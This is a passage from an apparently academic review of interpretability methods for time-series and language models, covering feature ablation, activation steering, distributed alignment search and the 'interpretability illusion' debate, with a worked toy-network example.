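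Other studies examine foundation models, large networks trained on many kinds of series so they can forecast new ones without retraining. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) used sparse autoencoders to divide the activity of a 710-million-parameter forecasting model into features, then switched off one feature at a time. All 392 removals made the forecasts worse, which Mishra takes as proof that every tested feature matters. The largest effect came from removing a feature in the middle of the encoder (the half of the model that reads the series), where many features respond to sudden changes in level.

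The results for the encoder's last layer cast doubt on that conclusion. Removing each of 200 features there individually increased the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. But removing all 200 together left the error essentially unchanged, at 3.58 compared with 3.59. A likely explanation is that the first comparison used the unmodified network as its reference, so each increase came mostly from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. TimeSAE's score has the same weakness.

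Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, found much weaker effects in a small one-layer forecasting transformer. Making its ten most active features five times stronger changed the forecasts by only about 0.031 on average, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The most active features may not be the most influential, and Yıldırım suggests that the network may spread its computation over redundant parts.

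Redundancy is common in larger models. In *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) switched off 28 percent of the attention heads and two other components in the forecasting model TimesFM 2.5, and its error rose by only about 6 percent. In another model, Chronos, however, removing a single sharply focused head could stop the model from copying patterns from the past series. If a network computes a clause in two places, exchanging the values in only one of them may leave the output unchanged. A failed exchange is therefore evidence against a particular alignment, and rejecting the formula requires ruling out the other plausible alignments.

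In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) changed a model's output in chosen ways by editing its internal activity. They subtracted its typical activity on constant series from its typical activity on waves, then added the difference while the model processed a constant series, which made the output periodic. They also added a trend, and turned a normal heartbeat into one classified as abnormal. This shows that the added activity can produce a wave, but not that the model uses the same activity to detect waves, or that it combines wave detection with other conditions as a formula would.

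### Can an intervention create the step it appears to find?

A network may represent a clause by a combination of units instead of a single one. Researchers therefore also copy activity along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units. If $u_b$ and $u_s$ are the activities for the base and the source, and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the new activity is

$$u_b + \big((u_s - u_b)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

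A method called distributed alignment search learns the direction from data. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is this the subspace you are looking for?* that intervening on such a direction can produce "interpretability illusions" by making the output depend on units that have no influence in a normal run. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected that description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

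Both papers discuss a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with the values $H_1 = x$, $H_2 = 0$ and $H_3 = x$, and its output is $2H_2 + H_3$. In a normal run only $H_3$ matters, because the output ignores $H_1$ and $H_2$ is always 0. The disputed direction gives equal weight to $H_1$ and $H_2$:

| Run | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $H_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, $x = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
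| Source, $x = 5$ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after copying $H_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after copying the disputed direction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both exchanges change the output to 5, so both have perfect interchange intervention accuracy. But the disputed direction works by reading the input from $H_1$, which does not affect the output, and writing it to $H_2$, which is otherwise never active.

According to Wu and colleagues, Makelov and co-authors detect illusions by splitting a direction into a part that the next layer ignores and a part that it reads. They then copy along only the second part, and call the direction illusory if the effect becomes much smaller. Wu and colleagues show that this criterion also rejects $H_3$, the unit that everyone agrees is right, because the output falls from 5 to 1.8. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the disputed direction, so the criterion counts more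 strongly against $H_3$ than against that direction.

Wu and colleagues add that the original code rescales each part to length 1, which they say makes the apparent illusion larger. In this network, though, rescaling removes the illusion, because the output is then 5 for both directions. This weakens their counterexample, but the criterion still fails to separate the two directions with or without rescaling.

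Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. In that experiment, the model reads a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and it must supply the recipient's name. The researchers looked for a direction that records which name came first. The interchange intervention accuracy was at most 4.2 percent among the units inside a layer's feed-forward block, where Makelov and co-authors reported an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. The accuracy reached 70 percent in the main channel between layers.

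Makelov and co-authors used a different score, the proportional fall in the model's preference for the right name. Wu and colleagues point out that if the probability of that name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, this score is about 50 percent even though the model's answer stays the same. They also criticise a second experiment on factual recall, which fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer, so it needs to be tested on facts that were not used to fit it.

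Wu and colleagues consider the disputed effects real facts about how networks represent information. They note that there are two ways to read a computation such as $x - x + x$ as copying $x$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that a network has only one ideal internal explanation.

A formula should be judged by whether the network uses its steps in a normal run. Setting $H_1$ and $H_2$ to 0 leaves the output correct for every input, so the network doesn't need them, even though the exchange succeeded. A tester can add this check to an interchange intervention. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) also suggests setting parts of a neural network only to values that actually arise in it. This restriction would rule out the disputed exchange if the tester considers each unit separately, because $H_2$ is never 2 in a normal run, but would allow it if the tester treats the direction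 as a single quantity, because the copied value does arise in the source run.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) identifies a different limit, proving that copying activity into one place at a time can miss interactions between places. For certain connections, this method misses 30 percent of the dimensions of the possible cubic relationships between two places, and 71.4 percent for five. The 30 percent matches the share of terms in a two-variable cubic polynomial that involve both variables, which is three of ten ($xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$). In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible when the researchers changed both places together.

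"And" is an interaction of this kind. If a base series has neither an early peak nor a steady stretch afterwards, copying only $P$ or only $S$ from an alarm series leaves the first network's output at "no alarm", so both units look irrelevant. Copying $P$ and $S$ together triggers the alarm. A test of a two-clause formula should therefore exchange each clause separately and then both together.
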